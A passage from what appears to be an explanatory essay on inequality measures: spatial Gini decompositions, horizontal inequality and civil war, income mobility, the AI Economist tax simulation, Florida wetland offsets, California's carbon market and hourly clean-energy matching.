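where aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Dividing both sides by 2n²μ splits the Gini into a neighbour part and a non-neighbour part. In the four-region row 1, 1, 3, 3, neighbours hold 25 per cent of the differences, so the Gini of 0.25 splits into 0.0625 and 0.1875. In the row 1, 3, 1, 3, they hold 75 per cent, and the two parts swap sizes.

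These percentages need a benchmark, because they depend on how many pairs are neighbours. On the road, three of the six pairs share a border, so neighbours would hold half of the differences on average if incomes were assigned to regions at random. On most maps, neighbours are a small minority of pairs, so non-neighbours would hold most of the differences even by chance. Rey's *Spatial Inequality* reports that non-neighbours held 90 per cent of the income differences between Mexican states in 2000, compared with the 86 per cent expected by chance. The excess is small but probably not luck, since none of the random maps in the test had a share as high as the real map.

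PySAL corrects for the number of pairs by dividing the average difference between non-neighbours by the average difference between neighbours. In Mexico in 1940 this ratio was 1.52, compared with 0.92 on a shuffled map. The rounded percentages for 2000 imply a ratio between 1.3 and 1.6. From 1940 to 2000 the Gini fell from 0.354 to 0.258. So the states became more equal, but there is no clear sign that rich and poor states became more mixed on the map.

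A more recent index uses ranks. It takes the average income of each region's neighbours, ranks the regions by that average, and recalculates the Gini with these ranks in place of the regions' own. The ratio of the result to the ordinary Gini is

γ = Cov(income, rank of neighbours' average) / Cov(income, own rank),

where Cov is the covariance. It is 1 if the regions and their surroundings rank in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

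| Incomes along the road | Gini | Neighbours' share of differences | Non-neighbour to neighbour ratio | Rank index γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 1/3 | −1 |

The rank index is the same for the last two rows. In 1, 3, 3, 1, each poor region has only a rich neighbour, while each rich region has one rich and one poor neighbour. Ranking the regions by their neighbours' average income therefore exactly reverses their ranking by own income, even though the two rich regions are side by side.

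For Italy in 2011, γ was between 0.52 and 0.56, depending on whether it was calculated with the five, seven or ten nearest provinces. With five neighbours, it fell from 0.66 in 2000 to 0.51 in 2010 and was back at 0.65 by 2015. Most of the fall came after 2007, so the economic crisis seems to have weakened the geographical pattern. The Gini changed little, staying between 0.165 and 0.180 from 2000 to 2015.

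A γ of 0.53 describes how closely Italian provinces resemble their surroundings, but it is little help in estimating how equal Italy would be if they didn't. It is not the share of Italian inequality that is due to geography. If γ were such a share, the alternating row, which has a γ of −1 and a Gini of 0.25, would have a spatial part of −0.25 and a non-spatial part of 0.5.

Analysts can also sort the regions into groups before measuring inequality. The Theil index, unlike the Gini, splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. *Spatial Inequality* groups Mexico's states into five large regions and finds that differences between those regions accounted for 34 per cent of the inequality in 2000, compared with an average of 14 per cent on random maps. But once each state is in a group, the calculation makes no further use of the map. The groups don't have to be regions,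 and economists had already used the method for occupations, sexes and races.

### Gaps between groups and civil war

Suppose four people belong to two ethnic groups, two in each. If the first group's incomes are 1 and 1 and the second's are 3 and 3, the second group earns three times as much. If each group has one income of 1 and one of 3, the groups earn the same. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 in both cases. The economist Frances Stewart calls gaps between culturally defined groups horizontal inequality, as opposed to vertical inequality between individuals. Her definition covers political power, social status and cultural recognition as well as money.

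Policies can change inequality within groups and inequality between groups separately. If the richer group's incomes change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3 while the poorer group's stay at 1 and 1, the Gini falls from 0.31 to 0.25, but the richer group still earns three times as much as the poorer one.

The distinction became important in research on civil war. Two of the most influential studies, by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003 and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler in 2004, used the Gini as one measure of grievance and found no evidence that economic inequality raised the risk of war. Collier and Hoeffler argued that all societies may have groups with exaggerated grievances, in which case grievances can't explain why only some societies have rebellions.

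Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, thought that these studies had measured the wrong thing, because it is organised groups that fight civil wars. No survey recorded the incomes of ethnic groups worldwide, so they estimated these incomes from maps. They laid the settlement areas of politically relevant ethnic groups over a grid of economic output in 1990, added up the output in each group's area and divided by its population. In Yugoslavia, the estimates were high for Slovenes and Croats and very low for the Albanians of Kosovo.

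Their main measure of inequality is [ln(g/G)]², where g is a group's output per head and G is the average for all groups in the country. It is zero for a group at the average, and the same for a group at half the average as for one at twice the average. They looked for outbreaks of fighting between 1991 and 2005 in which rebels claimed to act for a group and recruited from it. They excluded groups of under 500,000 people, for which the map estimates are unreliable. This left 3,967 observations, each of one group in one year, and 42 outbreaks.

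The estimated coefficient was 1.73, after controls for national income, group size and other factors. So the odds of an outbreak were about 2.3 times as high for a group at half or twice the average as for a group at the average, and about 8 times as high for a group at a third or three times the average. Exclusion from central government separately multiplied the odds by about 3.2. Poor and rich groups both had higher risks when the researchers estimated them separately. Poor groups may feel that the state has neglected them, and rich groups may feel that they are subsidising everyone else.

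The sample has only 42 outbreaks, and the size of the effect varies a lot between samples. The coefficient drops to 0.67 when small groups are included, and to about 0.66 when the analysis goes back to 1946, using the 1990 gaps for earlier years. At either value, a group at twice the average has only about 1.4 times the odds of an outbreak that a group at the average has. The result held in several other checks, including one that removed groups already fighting in 1990. Subtracting oil income even strengthened the association for rich groups. But the association held only for wars over territory, not for wars over control of the government.

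The map method credits output to whoever lives in the area, so a rich and a poor group that share a grid cell appear to have the same income there. It also excludes groups that are spread over a whole country. Cederman and colleagues found very little variation in the data for Myanmar, despite large known gaps between its centre and periphery. Errors like this probably make the estimated effect too small.

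Cederman and colleagues compared groups rather than countries, but they also studied different years and a narrower class of wars, so none of this proves that the Gini failed in the earlier studies because it ignores groups. A fairer test would compare both kinds of inequality across the same countries. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch tried this in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014) because they recognized that studies of groups are hard to compare with studies of countries. Their country-level indices of the gaps between ethnic groups predicted civil war much better than conventional measures of inequality did. Two of the three had worked on the 2011 study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

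Østby's *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (2008) provides somewhat more independent support because it uses household surveys in developing countries. According to Cederman and colleagues, it linked conflict to social gaps between groups but found weaker evidence of a link with economic gaps.

The Gini may still be the better measure for other kinds of violence. The political scientist Nicholas Sambanis suggested in 2005 that inequality between individuals could matter for popular revolutions and class conflict, even if gaps between groups drive ethnic and secessionist wars. This seems plausible, because income divides the sides in a class conflict.

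### Whether the same people stay poor

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman compared two societies with the same distribution of annual income. In one, families often move up or down the distribution from year to year, and in the other every family keeps the same position. Friedman thought the rigid society was clearly more unequal.

Suppose that four families have incomes of 1, 1, 3 and 3 in each of two years, so the annual Gini is 0.25. If every family's income stays the same, their two-year totals are 2, 2, 6 and 6, and the Gini of these totals is still 0.25. If the rich and poor families swap incomes in the second year, all four totals are 4 and the Gini is 0. Measuring income over a longer period therefore makes the index reflect mobility.

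The mobile society is less clearly better than Friedman made it sound. If families can't save or borrow, all four families in the mobile society are poor for one year, while two families in the rigid society are poor in both years. A two-year total treats the mobile families as if they had a steady income of 2, which overstates how well off they are.

Figures on who benefits from economic growth have a similar problem. A growth incidence curve shows how much income rises at each point in the distribution. It compares, say, the poorest tenth in one year with the poorest tenth ten years later, though these may be different people. A non-anonymous growth curve instead sorts people by their starting income and follows them. When the four families swap places, the growth incidence curve is flat at zero, while the non-anonymous curve shows the poor gaining 200 per cent and the rich losing two thirds.

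Real data on places also show the difference. The figures below, from the data in *Spatial Inequality*, give output per head in 2000 as a multiple of its 1940 level for the first five Mexican states in alphabetical order.

| Rank (poorest first) | State in 1940 | State in 2000 | Growth at this rank | Growth of the 1940 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chiapas | Chiapas | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Campeche | Baja California Sur | 6.9 | 9.6 |
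| 3 | Baja California Sur | Aguascalientes | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Aguascalientes | Baja California | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | Baja California | Campeche | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Growth by rank suggests that the lower ranks did well, but it doesn't show that Campeche went from second poorest to richest while Chiapas stayed at the bottom. The last column also needs careful reading, because Campeche's output includes a large oil industry and its residents' incomes may have grown much less than its output.

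Following the same people over time can mislead too. Suppose everyone has a long-run average income of 2 but earns either 1 or 3 each year, at random. On average, those who earned 1 in the first year will gain 100 per cent in the second, and those who earned 3 will lose a third. The curve then makes the poor appear to be doing much better, although nobody's prospects have changed. Errors in reported income have the same effect. Ranking people by their average income over several years reduces the problem but requires longer records.

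### The AI Economist

The Gini can be used to choose policies as well as to describe inequality. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a system to set taxes that maximise a score based on the Gini. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring a reward.

Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. The workers are learning programs as well, and each tries to earn coins without too much effort. A run has ten tax periods. At the start of each, the planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and at the end the revenue is shared equally among the workers. The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity:

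score = (1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × Σᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of coins that worker i has accumulated after tax, N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index of the xᵢ. The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality 0 when one worker has all the coins.

The product can be simplified, because the Gini has the total number of coins in its denominator and productivity is that same total. What remains is the total minus the sum of the differences between all pairs of workers, divided by N − 1. With the workers in order from poorest to richest, this equals

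score = Σᵢ [2(N − i)/(N − 1)] xᵢ.

For four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin for the poorest worker adds 2 to the score, while one for the richest adds nothing unless taxes redistribute some of it. Each worker's weight depends only on their income rank, so the objective doesn't account for anything else that distinguishes them.

The planner's score was 16 per cent higher than the next best system's, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, which implies a score about 31 per cent higher. The comparison with Saez somewhat favours the planner, because it was trained on the score used to compare them. Zheng and colleagues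 note that their version of the Saez formula didn't explicitly aim to maximise this product of equality and productivity.

People recruited online also played a version of the game without trading, under a tax schedule from the simulation, and earned real money. The schedule scored about as well as the Saez schedule and significantly better than no taxes. It beat all the alternatives on another measure, which gives more weight to poorer players.

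In a later version published under the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report a smaller advantage over Saez of 12 per cent in one four-worker economy. They also report an 8 per cent gain on an alternative objective, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. In a simple one-step economy, where the Saez formula is optimal, the system found the same policy, which is good evidence that the learning method works. The researchers say their conclusions about taxes are not meant for the real world.

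The score does not take location into account. The map has four quadrants, mostly separated by water and with different resources, and the planner can see all of it. But if a worker from a barren quadrant swapped coins with one from a rich quadrant, the score would stay the same. The score also has no term for groups.

The score does register whether the same workers stay poor, because coins accumulate over all ten periods. Applied to the two-year totals of the four families, it gives 10.7 for the rigid society and 16 for the mobile one. Apart from discounting, it ignores only the timing of each worker's good and bad periods. The simulated workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their taxes. That would be risky for a household with rent to pay, but in the simulation a bad period does no harm beyond the lost coins.

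The experiments could hardly have revealed any harm from ignoring place or group. The workers' starting places and skills are random, so no type of worker is consistently stuck in a poor quadrant. The planner must also apply the same schedule to everyone, so it can't single out a region or group. It could still change the gaps between groups indirectly. Suppose one group has incomes of 0 and 10 and another has 4 and 4, so the first is ahead by 1 on average. An 80 per cent tax on income above 4, shared out equally, leaves 1.2 and 6.4 in the first group and 5.2 and 5.2 in the second. If nobody changes how much they work, the score rises from 8 to 12.8, but the gap between the groups reverses and grows, leaving the first behind by 1.4. Some people would welcome this as help for the poorest person, while others would worry about how the first group will react, which the score doesn't reflect.

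Newer tax designers use large language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its system produced the best social outcome of the four tax systems it tested, again ahead of Saez. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates 100 workers with a small language model and compares its planner with the Saez and US tax schedules on overall social welfare. It draws the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey, and each worker keeps the same skill for the whole run. That survey also records where people live and their race, so researchers could at least report how such a planner's taxes change the gaps between places and groups, even if its objective leaves them out.

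## Wetland offsets and carbon markets: two totals that ignore place

The AI Economist's taxes were only simulated, but developers, landowners and factories have responded for decades to environmental rules based on totals that ignore place. US wetland policy tries to keep the total amount of wetland from falling, but allows wetland destroyed in one place to be replaced in another. California's carbon market limits the state's greenhouse gas emissions, and which factories emit less depends on how they trade permits.

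### No net loss and mitigation banks

The continental United States has lost about half of its wetlands since European settlement. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush promised "no net loss" of those that remained, and the next two presidents repeated the pledge. The main legal tool for keeping it is the Clean Water Act of 1972, under which anyone who wants to fill a wetland usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers (Salzman and Ruhl, *No Net Loss*, 2005). Applicants are supposed to avoid the wetland if they can, then limit the damage, and then make up for the rest by restoring, improving or creating wetland.

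For years the Corps preferred replacement wetlands on or beside the building site. That kept wetlands near the same people, but many of the replacements did not function as wetlands. Developers planted what the permit listed and left, and officials rarely came back to check. A review of 58 projects around San Francisco Bay found that two had succeeded.

Mitigation banks became the favoured alternative in the 1990s. A bank restores a large wetland, gets it approved, and sells credits to developers. Suppose the Corps lets a developer fill 25 acres on condition that someone restores 50. The developer buys 50 acres' worth of credits from a bank, and the bank becomes legally responsible for looking after the restored land. In Libertyville, Illinois, a company turned 80 acres of former corn fields into a bank for $1.2 million and sold credits to developers for about $65,000 an acre. The United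 States had five banks in 1985 and more than a hundred in 1995.

Wetland banks have advantages. One large site is easier to inspect than dozens of small ones, and it can support more kinds of wildlife, although some species do better in scattered small wetlands. But the trade lacks an ordinary check on quality, which is a buyer who cares whether the product works. The developer only wants a permit and the bank only wants approval to sell credits, so neither has a reason to care about features of the wetland that the rules don't count.

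The rules measured very little about each wetland. Of 36 wetland banks set up after 1994 that Salzman and Ruhl examined, 19 measured their credits in acres, 15 scored some ecological function, such as habitat, and two relied on professional judgment. Between 1993 and 2000 the Corps allowed developers to fill about 24,000 acres and required about 42,000 in return, or roughly 1.8 acres for each acre lost. In 2001 the National Academy of Sciences nonetheless concluded that the programme was failing to prevent a net loss of wetland functions, and it didn't trust the acreage data either.

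Requiring more acres doesn't make up for putting them in the wrong place. A wetland upstream of a town can hold back flood water. If a developer fills it and pays for twice as much wetland downstream, the total area increases but the town loses that protection.

### Where the wetlands went

Developers want to build on wetlands where land is expensive, and mitigation banks want large tracts where it is cheap, so on cost grounds trading should move wetlands out of towns. Ruhl and Salzman (2006), in *The Effects of Wetland Mitigation Banking on People*, checked this for every bank in Florida and the building sites that used its credits. According to a summary of the results in Ruhl, Salzman and Goodman's *Implementing the New Ecosystem Services Mandate* (2009), the replacement wetland was on average more than fifteen miles from the original, in a markedly more rural place. Studies in Virginia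 and around Chicago also found that wetlands moved out of towns.

Representatives of the banking industry replied that urban wetlands are often stressed, isolated and of little value to wildlife. That may be true, but a poor habitat can still soak up storm water. They also argued that local governments already make developers replace lost water storage. Ruhl and colleagues doubt that a small pond in the corner of a housing estate also filters water, recharges groundwater and cools the air as the old wetland did.

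The bankers' economic argument is harder to answer. Land in town may be worth more as buildings, and residents might prefer a shopping centre to a marsh. Ruhl and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether moving the wetlands raised or lowered overall welfare, and that the towns might one day grow out to meet the banks. In 2009 nobody had the data to compare residents' losses with developers' gains.

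### Putting a price on the move

Aronoff and Rafey (2023), in *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, made that comparison for Florida, at least for floods. The study, which the *American Economic Review* published in May 2026, combines records of all the state's wetland credit sales from 1995 to 2018 with satellite and aerial maps of land cover at 30-metre resolution and federal flood insurance claims. The credit prices came from a private broker and public records requests. The data cover 107 banks and 30 regional markets, which contain 1,004 local watersheds.

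Florida inspectors score each wetland with a uniform method that covers biodiversity and ecological condition, rather than just counting acres. The score determines how many credits a developer must buy or a mitigation bank may sell, but it doesn't directly include the protection a wetland gives to nearby buildings. Within a trading region, a credit from empty countryside therefore counts the same as one from the edge of a city.

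The maps show the same movement that Ruhl and Salzman found. Buildings and roads already covered a median of 32.5 per cent of the land in the watersheds that lost the most wetland, compared with 3 per cent in those with banks. Average flood claims roughly doubled in the first group, from $413,000 a year per watershed before 1996 to about $800,000 in 2016–2020, and roughly halved in the watersheds with banks. These averages can't show that the trade caused the floods, because new houses also mean more insured property and therefore more claims.

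To isolate the effect of wetlands, Aronoff and Rafey count only claims on buildings that were there before 1995. Their model is

expected claims = exp(0.245 ln Q − 0.093 asinh B + other factors),

where Q is the area of wetland that developers built on between 1996 and 2016 and B is the area of bank land. The function asinh behaves like a logarithm for large values but also works when a watershed has no bank. The other factors include claims from 1991 to 1995, official flood zones, existing development and new building on dry land.

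Doubling Q raises expected claims by about 18.5 per cent (a factor of 2^0.245). That is a small sum where floods rarely damage anything and a very large one in a built-up coastal district. Doubling the bank area lowers expected claims by about 6 per cent, but banks tend to be where there is little for floods to damage.

Aronoff and Rafey model the credit market to estimate the private value of building on wetlands. Landowners build if doing so is worth more to them than the credits cost, so the value of building can be estimated from how much it falls when credit prices rise. Strong demand also raises prices, which would distort the estimate, so they rely mainly on price differences that come from how much capacity banks had committed to years earlier. They find that a 1 per cent rise in the price reduces building on wetlands by roughly 1 per cent.

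They infer the banks' costs from where and when banks chose to open, since a bank should open only if it expects its sales to cover its costs. The estimated cost averages about $30,000 per credit. Banks' contracts, which the estimate did not use, show about $24,000 for land and restoration, so the model seems to be in the right range. Credits sold for about $88,000 on average.

Altogether, the development was worth about $2.85 billion to developers, and supplying the credits cost about $0.44 billion. The difference, $2.41 billion, is the private gain compared with leaving the wetlands where they were. The extra flood damage comes to $1.89 billion, which leaves a net gain of about half a billion dollars from the market.

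That surplus disappears at a lower discount rate. Losing a wetland raises flood damage every year from then on, and Aronoff and Rafey discount future damage at 5 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the damage is $2.64 billion, more than the private gain. Insurance claims also leave out much of the damage, since only about 39 per cent of Florida households in flood-risk zones had flood insurance in 2015.

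Applied to Florida, Taylor and Druckenmiller's 2022 national estimates imply flood effects more than ten times as large as Aronoff and Rafey's. Aronoff and Rafey object that, at that rate, lost wetlands would account for two or three times the rise in the state's flood claims. This is a good reason to doubt the larger figure for Florida, but it doesn't confirm the smaller one, whose upper tail depends on how the model treats past floods. Members of Aronoff's immediate family held investments in two Florida wetland banks during the study. However, the results are unfavourable to the industry, and the reform Aronoff and Rafey favour would cut the banks' profits.

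### A tax that varies by place

The reform would keep the credit market and add a tax on building on wetlands, equal to the expected flood damage in the watershed. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued that people should pay for the harm they do to others. Banks would receive a subsidy for the flood protection they provide.

The flood damage caused by developing wetland varies widely from place to place. If watersheds are ranked from least to most damage, developing one credit's worth of wetland a third of the way up the ranking causes about $6,600 of damage. Charging for that would make little difference to a developer already paying $88,000 for the credit. At the ninetieth percentile, the damage is $792,000.

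In this example, one developer would gain $200,000 per credit by building in the riskier watershed, and another would gain $150,000 per credit by building in the safer one. The table compares the local tax with a uniform tax of $97,000 per credit, the best single statewide rate Aronoff and Rafey found. For simplicity, the credit price stays at $88,000.

| Site | Developer's gain | Flood damage | No tax | Local tax | Uniform tax |
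|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | $200,000 | $792,000 | Builds | Doesn't build | Builds |
| Low risk | $150,000 | $6,600 | Builds | Builds | Doesn't build |

The uniform tax stops the harmless project because its developer can't afford the extra $97,000, but allows the harmful one because its developer can. Simulations of the whole Florida market show the same pattern, but less extreme.

| Florida, 1995–2020 | Actual market | Local tax | Uniform tax |
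|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland developed (acres) | 141,600 | 120,100 | 75,200 |
| Private gains, including tax revenue | $2.41bn | $2.06bn | $1.83bn |
| Flood damage | $1.89bn | $0.28bn | $0.71bn |
| Gains minus damage | $0.52bn | $1.78bn | $1.12bn |

The local tax reduces the area of wetland developed by only 15 per cent but reduces flood damage by 85 per cent, or $1.6 billion. The uniform tax reduces the area developed by almost half but leaves more than twice as much damage as the local tax does. Most of the harm came from a small part of the development, so a policy that targets that part can leave the rest alone.

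Aronoff and Rafey say the local tax preserves more than two-thirds of the private gains. From their figures, the share is about 86 per cent if the $185 million of tax revenue counts as part of the gains, and 78 per cent if it doesn't. Developers and banks would both lose something, but the state could return the revenue to the banks and leave them almost as well off as before.

No state has tried this. The simulation keeps the same banks in business, although some might not have opened if they had expected fewer sales, and it doesn't let landowners wait for a better price. Under different assumptions about how hard the banks compete, the simulated tax still prevents about 80 to 88 per cent of the flood damage and preserves about 81 to 86 per cent of the gains.

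### Pricing harm instead of scoring the pattern

This tax responds to place without measuring any spatial pattern. If qₕ is the amount of wetland that developers use up in watershed h, and dₕ is the expected damage per unit there, the bill is roughly

Σₕ dₕqₕ.

The old total, Σₕ qₕ, stays the same if development moves from a safe watershed to a dangerous one. The new total goes up because the dangerous watershed has a larger weight. But its formula has no term for neighbours, so unlike Moran's I, it does not measure whether the remaining wetlands form one block or a checkerboard.

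Neighbouring wetlands and watersheds don't seem to matter much in this case. Aronoff and Rafey added wetland fragmentation and cluster size to their flood model and couldn't detect an effect. Building on wetlands in one local watershed also didn't appear to affect floods upstream or downstream of it. The damage depends mainly on how many vulnerable buildings stand in the same watershed as the lost wetland.

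Rewarding clustering might even have made things worse. Florida already gives banks extra credits for restoring wetlands near existing conservation land, while developers fill wetlands beside existing buildings. The market may well have left the state's wetlands more clustered, and an objective that included Moran's I could have counted this as an improvement while flood damage rose.

This approach requires regulators to estimate the harm in every watershed. A few extreme places account for much of the damage, and their estimates are the least certain. For the worst of them, Aronoff and Rafey suggest that regulators could forbid developers from using credits, which requires knowing only that the damage is far greater than the value of building. The tax also covers only floods. Clean water and places for city children to see a heron would still depend on the official wetland score, and each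 would need its own estimate if the state wanted to price it by location.

### Limits on trading distance

Regulators already had a cruder way to keep replacements close. Each bank has a service area, and developers building outside it can't use its credits. Federal guidance from 1995 said this area should generally be no larger than the bank's watershed.

In 2008 the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency went further with a joint rule under which replacements should generally be in the same watershed as the loss. There they are most likely to replace both the lost ecological functions and the lost "services", the benefits people receive. The rule also directs officials to consider which services, such as flood control, people will still need near the original site. Ruhl and colleagues call it the first major federal rule to make these services an explicit factor in issuing permits.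 But it provided no way to measure them and left most decisions to "best professional judgment". Applicants don't have to report who benefits from the wetland they intend to fill.

"The same watershed" can also mean a very large area. The average trading region in Florida covers 1.15 million acres (about 1,800 square miles) and contains more than thirty local watersheds. A developer can therefore obey the rule and still move a town's flood protection to a place with hardly any houses.

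Much smaller regions would prevent this but would also destroy most of the market. With 107 banks and 1,004 local watersheds, roughly nine out of ten watersheds would have no bank. Developers there would have to go back to restoring wetlands themselves, which has a poor record, or give up building. Putting a small bank in every watershed isn't realistic either, because restoration has large fixed costs. A typical bank produces about 200 credits over its life, and a typical developer buys one.

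Florida's present regions are already small enough to weaken competition. Midway through the study period, the median market had a single bank. Yet some regions are still too large to keep flood protection where people need it.

Salzman and Ruhl described this trade-off in general terms in 2005. Regulators have to restrict who can trade with whom if the unit of trade leaves out something people value, but can let people trade more freely if the unit includes it. The local flood tax takes the second approach by adding the missing value to the price, so people can still trade credits across a whole region.

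### Why a carbon cap can ignore place

Carbon dioxide is a much better candidate for a total that ignores location. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Los Angeles warms the planet as much as a tonne from a remote desert. A regulator who cares only about warming loses nothing by letting factories trade their emissions.

But factories that burn fuel also release fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people who live downwind. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, study what happened to these pollutants after California opened its carbon market in 2013. The market covers facilities that emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in any year from 2009 to 2012. The state caps the number of permits and lowers the cap over time, and each facility must hold enough permits to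 cover its emissions. In 2025 California extended the programme to 2045 and renamed it Cap-and-Invest.

Poorer and minority communities in the United States tend to breathe dirtier air, and campaigners worried that factories near these communities would buy permits and carry on polluting. Their objections helped to halt the programme's development temporarily in 2011 and almost prevented its renewal in 2017.

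Whether trading has this effect depends on which factories can cut emissions cheaply. Suppose one factory upwind of a poor district emits 12 units, another upwind of a rich district emits 8, and a cap limits their combined emissions to 14. Each further unit costs a factory more to cut than the last, and this cost rises twice as fast for one factory as for the other. The cheapest way to meet the cap is for the factory with the slowly rising cost to cut 4 units and the other to cut 2.

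| | Poor district's factory | Rich district's factory | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Cuts cost more near the poor district | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Cuts cost more near the rich district | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Both districts get cleaner air either way, but the gap between them can grow or shrink. The carbon total is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which has happened. Outsiders can't work it out from theory either, because they rarely know what it costs a particular factory to cut its emissions. California's rules on local air pollution make prediction harder still, since they had already forced some factories to make more expensive cuts than others.

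### Did the gap widen in California?

Early evidence supported the campaigners. *Carbon Trading, Co-pollutants, and Environmental Equity* (Cushing and colleagues, 2018) compared regulated facilities' average emissions in 2011–2012 with those in 2013–2015. After trading began, 52 per cent of the facilities reported higher greenhouse gas emissions within the state. Neighbourhoods where emissions from nearby facilities rose had larger shares of poor residents and people of colour than neighbourhoods where they fell.

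Hernandez-Cortes and Meng reached a more favourable conclusion. Among the facilities they studied, the market reduced greenhouse gas emissions by 9 per cent a year between 2012 and 2017, and emissions of local pollutants by 3 to 5 per cent. The gap in pollution exposure between disadvantaged and other areas had been widening before 2013. It then narrowed by 6 to 10 per cent a year, depending on the pollutant, and by 2017 had returned to roughly its 2008 level.

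The comparison group explains part of the difference. Comparing the same facilities before and after 2013 combines the effect of the market with everything else that changed, including California's recovery from the recession. Suppose emissions rose by 3 per cent at regulated factories and by 8 per cent at similar unregulated ones. A before-and-after study would show an increase, although the market may have prevented a larger one. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng use facilities outside the market to remove these common influences. Unregulated facilities are smaller and may have been on a different path anyway, so the researchers also check whether the gap between the groups' trends changed when trading began.

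The before-and-after figures still matter to residents, though. If a local refinery emits more than it used to, people nearby are affected by the increase whether or not it would have emitted even more without the market. Cushing and colleagues describe what happened around regulated facilities, not how much of it the market caused.

The studies also cover different facilities. Power stations and refineries face other Californian climate rules, so a fall in their emissions might not result from carbon trading. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng leave such facilities out of their main analysis to make the market's effect easier to identify, but the remaining facilities account for only 5 per cent of the state's reported greenhouse gas emissions. They found similar changes in the gap when they added the others back, but acknowledge that they can't then separate the market's effect from that of the other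 rules. Their evidence is therefore good for the facilities in the main analysis but weaker for the rest of the market.

Cushing and colleagues assigned emissions to the neighbourhoods near each facility. But pollution from a chimney may come down many miles away, so the people most affected may not be those living nearest. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng used an atmospheric model to follow more than two million paths from facilities to the places downwind. When they instead assigned pollution to the facility's own postal area, or to circles of various sizes around it, their estimates of the gap became unstable. A second atmospheric model gave similar results to the first.

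This casts some doubt on any finding that rests on distance alone, including the pattern that Cushing and colleagues reported. It doesn't show that accounting for dispersal would reverse that pattern, because the two studies also differ in their facilities, years and comparison groups. The average also leaves out local differences, since the gap narrowed most for disadvantaged areas in the Central Valley but widened for a few in Los Angeles County.

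### Less pollution or a better arrangement?

If every factory cut its emissions by 5 per cent, pollution would fall by 5 per cent everywhere, and so would the gap between disadvantaged areas and the rest. A narrower gap therefore suggests that trading favoured disadvantaged areas only if the gap shrank by a larger percentage than pollution overall.

| Pollutant | Annual fall in emissions | Annual narrowing of the gap |
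|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 5% | 7% |
| Larger particles (PM10) | 4% | 6% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3% | 10% |

By this rough test, most of the improvement in particles could have come from lower emissions overall, while most of the improvement in nitrogen oxides came from the location of the cuts. The split is approximate because the emission figures are averages across facilities, and a large factory's cut affects more people than the same percentage cut at a small one. None of the three rows shows signs that trading moved pollution towards disadvantaged communities on average.

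Under a declining carbon cap, a poor district can get a smaller share of the improvement and still end up with cleaner air. Wetland trading has no comparable improvement in the total to soften its effects. A no-net-loss policy allows a town's wetland to disappear as long as another appears elsewhere, so the town loses flood protection even when the policy works as intended.

Cost influenced where wetlands were lost and where carbon was cut, but only in Florida's wetland market was there a clear reason to expect that influence to do harm. Valuable land tends to have many buildings nearby, and wetlands protect those buildings, so the wetlands that developers most wanted to fill were often the ones residents most needed. There is no equally strong reason to expect carbon cuts to be expensive near poor communities. They may be cheap there if the factories are old and inefficient, or expensive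 if the owners have already made the easy improvements to meet local air rules.

California could address any remaining local harm without changing the carbon cap by charging separately for particles and nitrogen oxides, based on where they land. Setting these charges would be harder than in Florida, where the flood tax can treat each local watershed separately. One chimney can affect many districts, so its rate would have to depend on the wind and on how many people live downwind.

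## Clean electricity counted by the year or by the hour

A company that calls itself "100% renewable" usually means that it bought as much clean electricity in a year as it used in that year. It can buy the electricity through long contracts with wind and solar farms, or buy certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour (MWh) of clean generation. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) explains that this method, called annual matching, does not account for when and where the company uses power. Google has made the "100% renewable" claim since 2017, Meta since 2020 and Amazon since 2023.

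Suppose a company buys the whole output of a solar farm, which is 100 MWh a day, all of it around noon. Let gₜ be the clean electricity the company has bought in hour t, and dₜ the electricity it uses in that hour. The annual score is Σgₜ / Σdₜ. The hourly score is

Σ min(gₜ, dₜ) / Σ dₜ,

where taking the smaller of the two numbers stops a surplus in one hour from covering a shortfall in another.

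| Company's daily demand | Annual score | Hourly score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MWh at noon | 100% | 100% |
| 50 MWh at noon, 50 MWh at night | 100% | 50% |
| 100 MWh at night | 100% | 0% |

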